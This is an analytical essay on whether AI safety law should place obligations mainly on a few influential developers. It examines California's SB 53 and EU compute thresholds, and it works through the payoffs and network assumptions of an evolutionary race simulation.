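# Whether AI regulation should concentrate obligations on the most influential developers

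## The question and the argument behind it

A legislature that wants to lower the risk of serious harm from advanced AI has to decide which companies its rules will cover. It can put the same safety duties on every company that develops AI models, from the largest laboratories to a ten-person start-up, or it can put heavy duties on a few developers and ask little or nothing of the rest.

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws aimed at the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Congress, several bipartisan proposals would impose mandatory duties, but none has become law, according to Tam's *United States*, written for the law firm Baker McKenzie. The AI company Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework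 behind that draft would cover a developer only if it makes very large models and has either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

Applying the same duties to every developer leaves no unregulated developers for risky work to move to, and no boundary for lawyers to dispute. But it also costs a start-up far more, relative to its means, than it costs a giant. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor requested, argue that good regulation is proportionate, with burdens that match the risk and fall on organisations with the resources to comply. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that few officials understand frontier AI development, and that a law covering too many companies would spread those officials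 thin.

Those reasons for targeting would also apply to banks or chemical plants. A more ambitious reason is that a few AI developers might set the standard of conduct for the whole industry, so that a law that made them careful would make nearly everyone careful. The way AI developers compete explains why anyone would doubt this argument, or need it.

### Why safety work can cost speed

Companies that build AI models try to release capable ones before their rivals do, because an early release can bring customers and investment. This competition is an AI race when developers can gain speed by skipping safety work. Testing a model for dangerous abilities occupies researchers and computers that could be working on the next model, and if the test results are bad, the developer has to fix the model or hold it back while competitors sell theirs. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous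 Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) includes both effects in a mathematical model of a race, where the careful developer spends resources on safety at every step and moves more slowly than the careless one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an example in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. He said the company held back the first version of its Claude model for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to set off a race. He thought the delay had real commercial consequences. Amodei was describing his own company's good behaviour, and nobody can know what an earlier release would have earned. Still, the example shows how a few months of caution can matter when a market is about to open.

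Some safety work pays for itself. Lockwood's *The Adolescence of Technology*, a set of notes on an essay by Amodei, quotes him as acknowledging that the science of steering models has some commercial benefits, and to that extent developers will do it without any law. The problem is precautions that cost a developer more than they earn. Amodei expects a more intense commercial race to make it harder to focus on the risk of models acting on their own, and he sees legislation as the only solution.

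A developer may want everyone to take such precautions and still skip them, because a developer that takes them alone falls behind while the danger from its rivals remains. This is the standard argument for a law that binds all competitors at once. A law that binds only some of them seems to give the others an advantage, and anyone who favours concentrated duties has to explain why that advantage would not make the law fail.

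### Thresholds and duties

A law that singles out a few developers needs a trigger, a measurable property that brings a developer or a model under a duty. A threshold is the value of that property at which the duty begins. Bommasani and colleagues give an example from finance, where American banks come under heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve once they hold $250 billion in assets.

In AI policy the most common trigger is training compute. During training, a developer's computers adjust the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. It is a practical trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts and so has time to prepare. It is also a rough proxy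 for what lawmakers care about. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, but training compute doesn't measure how many people will use a model or what they will do with it.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates.

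The duties vary widely. A duty to publish a safety framework requires a developer to explain how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and what it will do if it could. A testing duty requires the developer to check its models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Incident reporting requires it to tell a public authority when something has gone wrong, much as airlines and pilots do. Bommasani and colleagues see a particular advantage in incident reporting because the authority can learn about kinds of harm that nobody thought to list in advance.

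In an audit, outsiders check whether the developer does what it is supposed to do. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Oversight could be much stricter. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, without recommending it, the regime for nuclear power plants, which includes operating licences and continuous inspections.

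### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument for concentrating duties on the most influential developers runs as follows.

1. A few developers shape the safety conduct of the rest.
2. A law can pick out those few by a measurable trigger.
3. The law's duties make them reliably safe.
4. Developers outside the law cannot do comparable harm.
5. Developers outside the law follow the leaders and do not exploit their restraint.

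The conclusion is that safety duties on the few are enough.

The conclusion does not need all five premises. Any harm must come either from developers that the law covers or from developers that it does not. Premises 2 and 3, that the law identifies the right developers and that its duties make them safe, address the first group. Both must hold, because the law achieves nothing if its duties are useless or fall on the wrong companies.

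Uncovered developers might pose no serious problem for either of two reasons. They might be unable to do much harm however carelessly they work (premise 4), or they might be able to do harm but work carefully anyway (premise 5). The argument therefore needs premises 2 and 3, plus either 4 or 5. It also works if the weaker uncovered developers are harmless and the stronger ones are careful. It fails if an uncovered developer is both careless and able to do much harm.

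That shorthand omits premise 1, which is the main reason to believe premise 5. There could be other reasons (customers or insurers might insist that small developers meet the standards of large ones), but influence is the reason Cimpeanu and colleagues offer, based on a simulation in which a few well-connected developers with a fixed commitment to safety can lead most of the others to follow. Premise 1 supports only half of premise 5, because influence makes imitation more likely but does not by itself remove the temptation to exploit a rival's caution. A small developer might copy a leader's testing methods and also use the months the leader spends testing to win over the leader's customers.

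Premise 2 is also ambiguous. If the argument relies on imitation, the trigger has to cover the influential developers, but if it relies on outsiders being harmless, the trigger has to cover every dangerous developer, whether or not anyone imitates it. These need not be the same companies. A laboratory could train an extremely capable model and use it only in-house, for example to trade on financial markets, and it would be dangerous with very little influence over anyone. A company could also have plenty of influence while far from the frontier, if thousands of other firms built on its modest, cheap models.

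Premise 2 is initially plausible because the number of companies is small. The European Commission wrote in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a handful of companies developed the models with systemic risk, but that this might change. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten. Part of the reason is that developers made progress through ever larger training runs, which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes as having made the field relatively centralised and predictable. Such runs consume scarce computing hardware and energy, so regulators can see who is scaling up by tracking those resources. If developers find ways to build capable models with less of either, regulators will lose much of that visibility.

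Premise 3 is a strong claim about what a statute can do. A developer can publish a complete and honest safety framework that commits it to very little. California's legislators seem to have been aware of this gap, since SB 53 states that it is meant to create more transparency and that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. Transparency may well encourage due care, but encouraging due care falls short of making a company reliably safe.

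Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are a problem for premise 4. A developer that offers its model only through its own servers can later add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once the parameters are public, no one can recall the copies on other people's machines, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible. The report also estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks.

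An open-weight developer may be large enough for the law to cover, so openness alone does not refute premise 4. But the law will not cover most of the people who download and alter the model, and because the most advanced models are less than a year ahead, abilities found only in those models today may soon be available to these people. Bommasani and colleagues also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can produce a hugely influential and potentially risky model. Premise 4 may therefore be true of a given danger this year and false of the same danger next year. As it weakens, the argument depends more on premise 5.

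### "Suffices" and "heaviest"

People often confuse two conclusions. The stronger one is that it is enough to regulate only the most influential developers, and the weaker one is that those developers should have the heaviest obligations. The weaker conclusion can be true even if no developer ever imitates another, because most of the risk may arise inside a few companies.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI development carries 100 units of expected harm a year, 80 from a few large developers and 20 from all the others, and that a law covering only the large ones halves their share. The total falls to 60. If the others copy the leaders and halve their share too, the total falls to 50. If they instead take on riskier work that the leaders have given up, and their share rises from 20 to 30, the total is 70, still well below the original 100. The harm from uncovered developers would have to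 triple, from 20 to 60, to cancel out the law's benefit.

On these figures the weak conclusion is very robust. The strong one is not established even in the favorable case, because whether duties on the few are *enough* depends on whether society can live with the 50 units of harm that remain. The weak conclusion is robust because the large developers account for 80 units. If they accounted for only 30 and the others for 70, halving the large developers' share would save 15, and the harm from the others would have to grow by only about a fifth to wipe out the gain.

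The weak conclusion therefore requires much weaker assumptions. The trigger must identify the companies where most of the risk arises, and the duties must reduce that risk at a reasonable cost, though they need not make anyone perfectly safe. Uncovered developers must also not respond so badly that they cancel the improvement. Premise 1 is unnecessary because the conclusion doesn't depend on developers following one another. Premise 4 can be weakened to the claim that outsiders account for less of the harm, even if they could do comparable harm.

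Cimpeanu and colleagues support the strong conclusion, or something close to it. They suggest that careful interventions on a minority of developers can influence the entire population. Ball and Ramakrishnan defend something close to the weak conclusion. They accept that rules for large developers may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but they think such rules would be necessary even then, because the companies with the most powerful systems would still create risks that differ in kind or degree from everyone else's. They admit that they have no very good answer to the risks from all the other developers.

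The legislature that passed SB 53 also relied on the weaker form of the argument. In its findings, it cited a need to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged in a later finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary. Lawmakers would have had no reason to write that if they believed it was enough to place duties on a few developers. So SB 53 would keep most of its justification even if the simulation turned out to be a poor guide to real companies. It would be much harder to defend exempting a capable developer below the threshold on the theory that it will copy the leading developers.

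## The simulation in which a few safe developers steer the rest

Premise 1, that a few developers shape the safety conduct of the rest, relies heavily on one computer simulation. Cimpeanu and colleagues posted it as a preprint in December 2020 and published the final version in *Scientific Reports* in February 2022. The simulation uses no data about actual companies. Its imaginary developers, who number a thousand in the main experiments, compete, compare earnings and copy competitors that earn more. Whether safe conduct spreads therefore depends on how much developers earn from it.

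### What safe and unsafe developers earn

The underlying race comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers compete to finish a project that takes W rounds at speed 1. In each round they share a benefit b, the income from AI products they already sell, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. A safe developer pays a cost c each round and works at speed 1. An unsafe developer doesn't pay this cost and works at a higher speed s, so it finishes in W/s rounds.

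An unsafe developer faces two risks. In any round, its shortcuts come to light with probability p_fo. Customers then avoid its product, so it earns nothing for that round and a safe rival collects all of b. There is also a probability p_r that a disaster wipes out everything the unsafe developer has gained, including the prize. The payoffs count only what developers win and lose, not harm to the public.

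In one of their main cases, Cimpeanu and colleagues set c = 1, b = 4, B = 10,000, W = 100, s = 1.5, p_fo = 0.5 and p_r = 0.5. Unsafe developers are then half as fast again as safe ones, get caught in half of all rounds, and have an even chance of losing everything. Putting those values into the formulas gives these average earnings per round:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
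| A safe developer earns | B/(2W) + b/2 − c = 51 | (1 − p_fo)b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c = 1.8 |
| An unsafe developer earns | (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + (1 − p_fo)sb/(s + 1)) = 75.6 | (1 − p_r) × (sB/(2W) + (1 − p_fo²)b/2) = 38.25 |

Nearly all of this comes from the prize. Two safe developers finish together, so each gets half of the 10,000 prize over 100 rounds, or 50 a round, plus 2 from the market and minus 1 for safety work. A safe developer that faces an unsafe one never wins the prize, so its only income is its share of the market. Its rival wins the whole prize in fewer rounds, so the prize is worth 150 a round before the risk of disaster halves the total.

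A developer gets a higher payoff from unsafe conduct whether its rival is safe (75.6 rather than 51) or unsafe (38.25 rather than 1.8). Yet both developers do better if both are safe, with 51 each, than if both are unsafe, with 38.25 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is why a careful developer wants a law that binds everyone.

The risk of exposure does very little to deter unsafe development. Han and colleagues describe the chance of being found out as a simple form of regulation, but a developer that is found out loses only that round's income, not the prize. Even if exposure were certain in every round, an unsafe developer facing a safe one would still earn 75.

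This is an early race, meaning the prize is near enough to dominate the payoffs (B/W is much larger than b). In a late race, the prize is so distant that everyday earnings matter more, and the incentives are quite different.

### How much risk makes a dilemma

The trap exists only for a middle range of disaster risk. In an early race, b and c are small enough to ignore, so each developer earns B/(2W) if everyone is safe and (1 − p_r)sB/(2W) if everyone is unsafe. Developers as a group therefore earn more by being safe when p_r is greater than 1 − 1/s.

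For safe conduct to spread by itself, the risk has to be higher still. A safe developer earns B/(2W) from a safe rival and almost nothing from an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p_r) times sB/W from a safe rival and (1 − p_r) times sB/(2W) from an unsafe one. If half of a developer's rivals are safe and half unsafe, safe conduct earns more only when p_r is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the two limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, disaster is so likely that developers become safe without intervention. Between the limits, developers would earn more as a group by being safe but tend to become unsafe, so Han and colleagues think regulation is needed there. Below 0.33, unsafe conduct spreads and also earns the group more, so Han and colleagues regard safety rules there as a loss.

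They call that last range the innovation zone, but "innovation" in these models means skipping precautions when doing so raises developers' average earnings. At s = 1.5, the zone includes a 30% chance of disaster. A legislator who counted harm to the public would surely put its boundary somewhere else.

### Why the others copy a hub

Simulated developers do not work out their best move. At each step the program picks a developer A at random, then picks one of A's competitors, B, at random. A adopts B's conduct with probability

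p = 1 / (1 + e^(β(fA − fB)))

where fA and fB are the two developers' earnings and β sets how much earnings matter. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip. Cimpeanu and colleagues use β = 1, at which A copies a competitor that earns 1 unit more with a probability of 73%, and one that earns 5 units more with a probability above 99%. Earnings in the early race differ by far more than that, so developers nearly always copy a richer competitor and almost never a poorer one.

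f is a developer's *total* income, added up over all its competitors. In a population of 100 where everyone competes with everyone, each developer has 99 competitors, so any difference in income comes from conduct. If ten developers are safe, each safe one earns 621 and each unsafe one about 4,160, so nobody has a reason to copy the safe ones.

Now suppose that some developers have many more competitors than others. A hub might have 100 links (a round number, and rather large for a network of this size), half of them to safe developers. If the hub is safe, it earns 50 × 51 + 50 × 1.8, or 2,640. A small unsafe neighbour whose only two competitors are both safe earns 151. The hub earns more because it has 100 links, but the imitation rule doesn't adjust for that, so the small developer copies the hub and its income falls to 102.

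At first, this would work even better for an unsafe hub, which earns about 5,690 with the same mixed neighbours. But once the neighbours have copied their hub, the safe hub earns more. A safe hub whose 100 neighbours are all safe earns 5,100, while an unsafe hub whose neighbours are all unsafe earns 3,825 because it has no slow rivals left to beat. If the two hubs compete with each other and the unsafe hub now compares its earnings with the safe hub's, it becomes safe too, and its neighbours follow.

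The mechanism was described before the AI race model. Szabó and Fáth's review *Evolutionary games on graphs* (2007) explains it with a cooperator and a defector at two connected centres, each surrounded by many players with few links. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos found in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* (2012) that when players have unequal numbers of links, a prisoner's dilemma between pairs becomes a coordination problem for the whole population. Roughly, either cooperation or defection can take over once enough players adopt it.

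The outcome therefore depends heavily on when the two hubs compare incomes. If they do so early, while their neighbours are still a mix of safe and unsafe, the unsafe hub is richer and the safe hub copies it. The outcome also depends on the assumption that hubs never experiment. A safe hub with 100 safe neighbours could raise its income from 5,100 to 7,560 by becoming unsafe, but under the rule it can only copy a competitor, and none of its small neighbours is richer than it is. If real firms do experiment, the model may fit them poorly.

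### What happens without any intervention

Cimpeanu and colleagues ran the race on two kinds of scale-free network, in which most developers have few links and a few have very many. They built the first kind by adding developers one at a time and linking each to two existing developers, favoring those that already had many links. In the second kind, they linked each newcomer to two developers that already competed with each other, which produced many triangles of competitors, or clustering. In both kinds, developers with twice as many links are about eight times rarer.

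Each network had 1,000 developers, each linked to an average of 4 others. The team built 10 networks of each kind and ran the simulation 25 times on each, so every published data point averages 250 runs. Each run began with a random mix of safe and unsafe developers and lasted 10,000 generations. Each developer had, on average, one chance per generation to change its conduct.

For comparison, they used a fully connected population of 100 developers and a square grid of 1,024, where each developer competed only with its four nearest neighbours. The grid is a good control because its developers also have four links on average. If safety improved merely because each developer had few competitors, it would improve on the grid too.

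Results on the grid were almost identical to those in the fully connected population, apart from a little safe conduct near the top of the dilemma range, and allowing eight neighbours instead of four made no real difference. On the scale-free networks, unsafe conduct fell for almost every combination of speed and risk, and it fell further on the clustered ones. Inequality in the number of links seems to cause this reduction, because when the team divided each developer's income by its number of links, the results returned to roughly those of the grid.

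The dilemma range shrank on scale-free networks but did not disappear. Most of the improvement came in the upper part of the range, at disaster risks such as 0.65 and 0.78, where hubs turned safe more readily than other developers and led the shift to safe development. Hubs did not help near the bottom of the range, where Cimpeanu and colleagues accept that regulators would still have to restrain developers.

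### Committed developers

In all these runs the hubs could change their conduct. The next experiment made some developers always act safely, whatever they earned. Cimpeanu's team call them zealots or "pathological" players, though "committed developers" is a gentler name. A committed hub does not switch when an unsafe rival earns more early on, so it stays safe long enough for its neighbours to copy it.

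The experiment assumes premise 3. The program makes committed developers reliably safe, at no expense to any regulator and with no possibility of evasion. The results can show what happens to the rest of the industry if such developers exist, but not whether a law can create them.

Cimpeanu and colleagues count a developer as a hub if it has at least a third as many links as the best-connected developer in its network. They don't say how many developers qualify, but a rough calculation from the way the networks grow gives about ten in every 1,000. They made developers committed in order of how many links they had, starting with the best-connected.

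In the early race with a disaster risk of 0.5, unsafe conduct fell sharply as the hubs became committed to safety. It fell more slowly as the best-connected developers below hub level joined them, then soon levelled off. Beyond that point, a regulator who committed more developers to safety would gain little from others imitating them.

The team then reversed the order in which the same group, the best-connected 10% of the population, committed to safety, so that the largest hubs came last. The steep early rise in safety did not appear. Since both versions end with the same hundred or so committed developers, the difference must come from who commits first. This is the study's best evidence for concentrating obligations on influential developers, because it separates the effect of a developer's position from the effect of how many developers commit. In the fully connected population, where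 no position is better than another, committing 10% of developers barely changed the behavior of the other 90%. The incomes of 621 and 4,160 calculated above show why.

When the risk of disaster was only 0.1, committed hubs reduced unsafe conduct much more gradually, and most other developers continued at full speed. At that risk, an unsafe hub among unsafe neighbours earns 6,885, while a safe hub among safe neighbours earns 5,100, so copying no longer favours safety in the long run.

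Cimpeanu and colleagues present this as good news, since a regulator unsure of the risk could commit the hubs to safety with little harm to innovation. On their definition of innovation, they are right. But the result also means that when each unsafe developer has a one-in-ten chance of disaster, committed leaders do not get most of the others to act safely. For anyone who considers a 10% risk unacceptable, regulating the leaders is not enough in this case.

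### The late race

For the late race, the team raised W from 100 to 1,000,000, which makes the prize worth a hundredth of a unit per round, and raised the chance of exposure to 0.6. With the prize so small, exposure now matters, because it takes away a round's income, which is almost all there is to earn.

At a disaster risk of 0.1, two safe developers earn about 1.01 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 1.16 each. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe developer earns 2.04 and the unsafe one 0.88, mostly because the safe developer takes the whole market whenever its rival is caught. Each developer therefore earns more by being safe, whatever its rival does, even though both would earn more if both were unsafe than if both were safe. This is the reverse of the usual dilemma, and it disappears at a risk of 0.3, where two unsafe developers earn only 0.90 each.

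Hubs lean towards unsafe conduct in a late race, whether or not it benefits the group. When Cimpeanu and colleagues placed a single developer committed to safety (0.1% of the population) in the largest hub, everyone became safe in most runs. This benefits the group at a risk of 0.3, but at 0.1 it eliminates the extra income from unsafe conduct, which in the model's terms stifles useful innovation. The team suggest that more flexible developers might avoid this loss, such as ones that start safe and then copy their rival's previous move.

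The payoffs partly explain this startling result. In this late race, an unsafe developer earns at most 1.16 per link and a safe one earns at least about 1.01. An unsafe developer would need at least 87 links to out-earn a safe hub with 100, so the largest hub earns more than almost any developer that compares incomes with it. In the early race, an unsafe hub with only 70 safe neighbours earns more than a safe hub with 100, so other developers can easily out-earn a single committed hub.

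The rules of the simulation also favour safe conduct. Developers change their conduct only by copying others, so unsafe conduct cannot return once every developer is safe, and one committed developer is enough to keep safe conduct from dying out. If developers occasionally invented new shortcuts, a single committed hub would have to win over its neighbours repeatedly, and it might not succeed.

### How few is too few

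Related models give further reason not to expect too much of a few hubs, though they concern cooperation in general and none simulates AI development. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) analyses the prisoner's dilemma on such networks and finds that cooperation becomes fragile if a hub defects, because other hubs linked to it are likely to follow. A law that missed one large developer could run into this problem. Kleineberg (2017), in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, found that under some conditions, groups of cooperators who shield one another from defectors sustain cooperation better than the most connected players do. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) finds that hubs lose much of their power to steer when players also conform to the majority around them.

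Cimpeanu's team tested the lower limit of their proposal in the paper's supplement. They made only a random 10% of the hubs committed, which on the rough count above could mean a single developer. They then raised each committed developer's income in the early race. In one version they added 200, as though the developer were winning the prize at double speed. In the other they added ten million, so that any competitor that compared incomes with a committed developer was certain to copy it.

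Even the subsidy of ten million made only a slight difference, probably because a subsidy makes the hub attractive to copy but does nothing for the developers that copy it. A small developer that becomes safe by imitating a subsidised hub still has a small developer's income, and it may next compare itself with an unsafe hub and switch back.

In the main text, Cimpeanu and colleagues claim that enforcing safety on a few well-connected developers can ease the race in nearly all cases. They add that the effect does not appear if the proportion of committed developers is too low, even with outside funding or faster development. In the supplement, they write more plainly that targeting a very small minority of highly influential developers is "not sufficient to mitigate the race tensions entirely".

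## Which of the simulation's assumptions hold for real AI companies

A simulation can leave out nearly everything about real companies and still be a good guide if it gets right the few assumptions that produce its result. In this simulation, safe hubs win over their neighbours because the way the program counts income makes hubs rich.

### Adding up income over rivals

Each link in the simulation is a separate race, so a hub with 100 competitors can win 100 prizes. When Cimpeanu and colleagues removed that advantage by averaging income over links, most of the improvement in safety disappeared.

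The earlier example shows why. The safe hub, with half its neighbours safe, earned 2,640 from 100 links, or 26.4 per link. Its neighbour, the unsafe small developer, earned 151 from two links, or 75.6 per link. Per link, the small developer does better, so it has no reason to copy the hub, and a hub that was free to change would copy the small developer.

When payoffs are averaged across links, a safe developer can still do better than an unsafe one. An unsafe developer with only unsafe rivals averages 38.25 per link, and a safe developer exceeds that once about three-quarters of its own rivals are safe. But that proportion is the same for a developer with four rivals as for a hub with a hundred, so being a hub is no longer an advantage.

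Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest reading the averaged version as one in which each link costs something to maintain. Real companies probably fall between the two versions. A developer can sell one model in many markets without retraining it, but every answer the model gives uses computing hardware, and a new market may need its own sales staff and lawyers.

If every link costs the same fixed amount per round, the hub in the example stays richer than its small neighbour until that cost reaches about 25, roughly half of what a safe developer earns from a safe rival. So the assumption is tolerable for a company with healthy margins, and the hub effect remains, but the effect weakens or disappears for a company that spends most of the income from each new market on serving it.

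### Whom developers copy, and why

Simulated developers can copy only the rivals they compete with. They copy a rich hub whether its money comes from its safety work or from its 100 links, whereas real managers would surely want to know which.

AI companies do copy one another. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that after OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering, in September 2024, nearly all the other frontier companies, including Google and DeepSeek, replicated the approach. But they were copying a technique that had visibly improved performance. A company this selective could adopt a leader's training methods without its safety procedures, unless it thought those procedures contributed to the leader's success. If developers discount the advantages of size in this way, the outcome should be close to the averaged case, with the hubs having little influence.

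People playing the race seem to follow a different rule. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 online participants who played in pairs and chose safe or unsafe development in each round. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. For a participant who had just played safe and was level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe as if the rival had played safe. After both players had played safe, participants who were ahead were less likely to play unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

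If companies behave like this, a committed hub might need no income advantage, because its safe conduct would encourage rivals to act safely too. But unsafe conduct would spread in the same way, and a small company has other rivals besides the hub. The experiment can't show which influence would be stronger, because each race had only two players and neither was a hub. The finding is also exploratory. The results supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses, which were about the level of risk and personal attitudes to risk.

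### A thousand developers or ten

The scale-free networks in the simulation had 1,000 members, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. If these companies all compete with one another, the better comparison is the simulation's fully connected population, where committed developers hardly affected the rest.

For example, suppose ten developers all compete with one another and nine are committed to safety. Under the early-race payoffs, the tenth earns 680 a round by being unsafe while each of the other nine earns 410, so the unsafe developer has no reason to copy the others.

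Developers have an even stronger incentive to take safety shortcuts if all ten are competing for a single prize. When all N developers are safe, each gets 1/N of the prize, but one that takes shortcuts gets the whole prize, and sooner. In an early race, a developer therefore gains from shortcuts whenever the risk of losing everything in a disaster is below 1 − 1/(sN), where s is the speed of unsafe development. At s = 1.5, that limit is 67% with two developers and 93% with ten.

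There is little behavioural evidence on larger races. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play races with two to five entrants and found that unsafe conduct did not steadily rise or fall as the number of entrants grew. The pattern depended on the model. Some models could recite the rules but failed to keep track of the race, so the results are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

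The assumption that companies compete for a single prize may be wrong. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, notes that existing models mostly treat AI development as winner-takes-all, and that it need not be where institutions favour cooperation, for example through shared safety benchmarks. A market with room for several lasting winners would be closer to the simulation's late race, where one committed hub was often enough.

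A small frontier helps legislators because a law can bind all ten companies directly, without relying on any of them to imitate another. Premise 1 would matter mainly for the many smaller developers that compete with one or two frontier companies, and a network with hubs is a more natural model for them.

### What measured networks show

Nobody appears to have published a measured network of competition or imitation among AI developers. The nearest substitutes are maps of business ties. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract such ties from public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. Their filtered map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties, mostly partnerships, supply arrangements and investments.

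Google has the most ties in the main categories, with 1,345, followed by NVIDIA (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981) and Anthropic (771). Eight organisations would be hubs by the simulation's rule because they have at least a third as many ties as Google: those five, plus Amazon, Meta and the data company Snowflake.

This network looks even more unequal than the simulated ones. The best-connected 10% of companies hold about 80% of the relationships between companies, while the top 10% in the simulation's scale-free networks hold a little over a third of the links. If competition were this concentrated, real hubs might have more influence than the simulated ones.

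That assumption is very uncertain. Cen and colleagues count a relationship once for every month in which a document reports it, so long-running partnerships weigh heavily. They also began by searching for 36 model providers by name, and the top fifteen organisations in their ranking are all on that list. Such a search would make those companies look somewhat like hubs even if they were not.

More seriously, Cen and colleagues removed competition from the analysis. NVIDIA is a hub because it sells chips to nearly everyone, which gives it power over AI developers but doesn't make it a rival whose safety conduct they would imitate. The public version of the dataset does label competitive relationships, so someone could try to map them.

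By contrast, nearly half the firms in a smaller map might count as hubs. *LLM Latent Edge Measurement* (2026) uses company disclosures to find 149 ties among about 42 firms, a count inferred from the reported density. The firms have between 1 and 20 ties each, with a median of 6, and the one-third rule would make a firm with seven ties a hub. The sample includes biotech companies and retailers, and it too records business dealings, so it can't show how AI developers compete. It does show that a network's shape depends a lot on who maps it and what data they use.

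The maps also show investment ties between developers, which the race leaves out. Cen and colleagues found such ties between Google and Anthropic, which both develop frontier models, in 40 separate months. A developer that owns part of a rival shares any losses it causes that rival, which should make racing less attractive. But small stakes have only a modest effect. With the early-race payoffs, a developer would need a claim on half of a safe rival's income for staying safe to be as profitable as racing ahead.

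### Developers that are mostly safe

Every developer in the simulation takes all the precautions or none of them. Real companies can test for some dangers and skip others, or behave well for years and then rush one release. Cimpeanu and colleagues assume that the risk of disaster grows with the number of precautions the winner has skipped, but their simulation includes no developer that skips only some of them.

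The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han allows that middle course, and its rules can make it tempting. A safe round moves a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe round 1.5 steps. Against a safe rival, a safe round earns 1 unit and an unsafe round earns 2.4. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100, or the players split it if they tie. The winner then loses everything with a probability equal to the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds it played unsafely.

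Take a race of nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 60% and a rival that is always safe:

- A player who is always safe ties and earns 59.
- A player who is always unsafe wins, but keeps its winnings only 40% of the time and earns 49 on average.
- A player who is unsafe once wins by half a step, runs a risk of less than 7% and earns 103 on average.

Safety would be the better choice here if a company had to be either completely safe or completely reckless, but not if it could take a single shortcut. The shortcut is especially profitable against the committed rival because that rival never responds. The same would be true against a company that the law requires to be safe in every round.

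Simulated developers that respond to their rivals might behave better or worse than committed ones. In the model that Fernández Domingos and Han built to explain their results, starting safe and then copying the rival's last move does best when the maximum risk is 90%. At 60%, starting unsafe and then copying does best, a strategy they note is often missing from earlier race models. Cimpeanu and colleagues expected conditional strategies to make little difference in an early race, at least where everyone has similar numbers of links. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) adds voluntary commitments to the race, but in a population without hubs. It is therefore unknown how committed hubs would fare among opportunists, though the nine-round example gives some reason for pessimism.

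### When one unsafe developer is enough

In the simulation, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. This assumption is unlikely to hold for a real AI catastrophe. If a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, careful developers would suffer along with everyone else.

If an unsafe developer's disaster also destroyed whatever its competitor had earned from their race, the incentives would change, mostly in favour of the hub argument. In the early race with a disaster risk of 0.5, two unsafe developers would earn about 19 each, down from 38, because each would keep its earnings only if neither had a disaster. Two safe developers would still earn 51 each. At a speed of 1.5, developers as a group would prefer safety at any disaster risk above 0.18, rather than above 0.33.

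The hubs' payoffs change in the same way. An unsafe hub with 100 unsafe neighbours would receive about 1,910, half of what it received before, while a safe hub with 100 safe neighbours would still receive 5,100. Exploiting a safe rival would still yield 75.6, so the temptation to do it would remain, but safe hubs' long-run advantage would be larger than before.

The simulation in Cimpeanu et al. measures the average share of developers that are unsafe. This suits harms that add up, such as fraud, where half as many careless companies might mean half as many victims. It is less suited to an irreversible catastrophe, where the important question is whether *any* developer causes one.

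If n unsafe developers each have an independent probability q of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 1%, a population of 1,000 developers would face these risks:

| Unsafe developers | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Average number of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 10 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |

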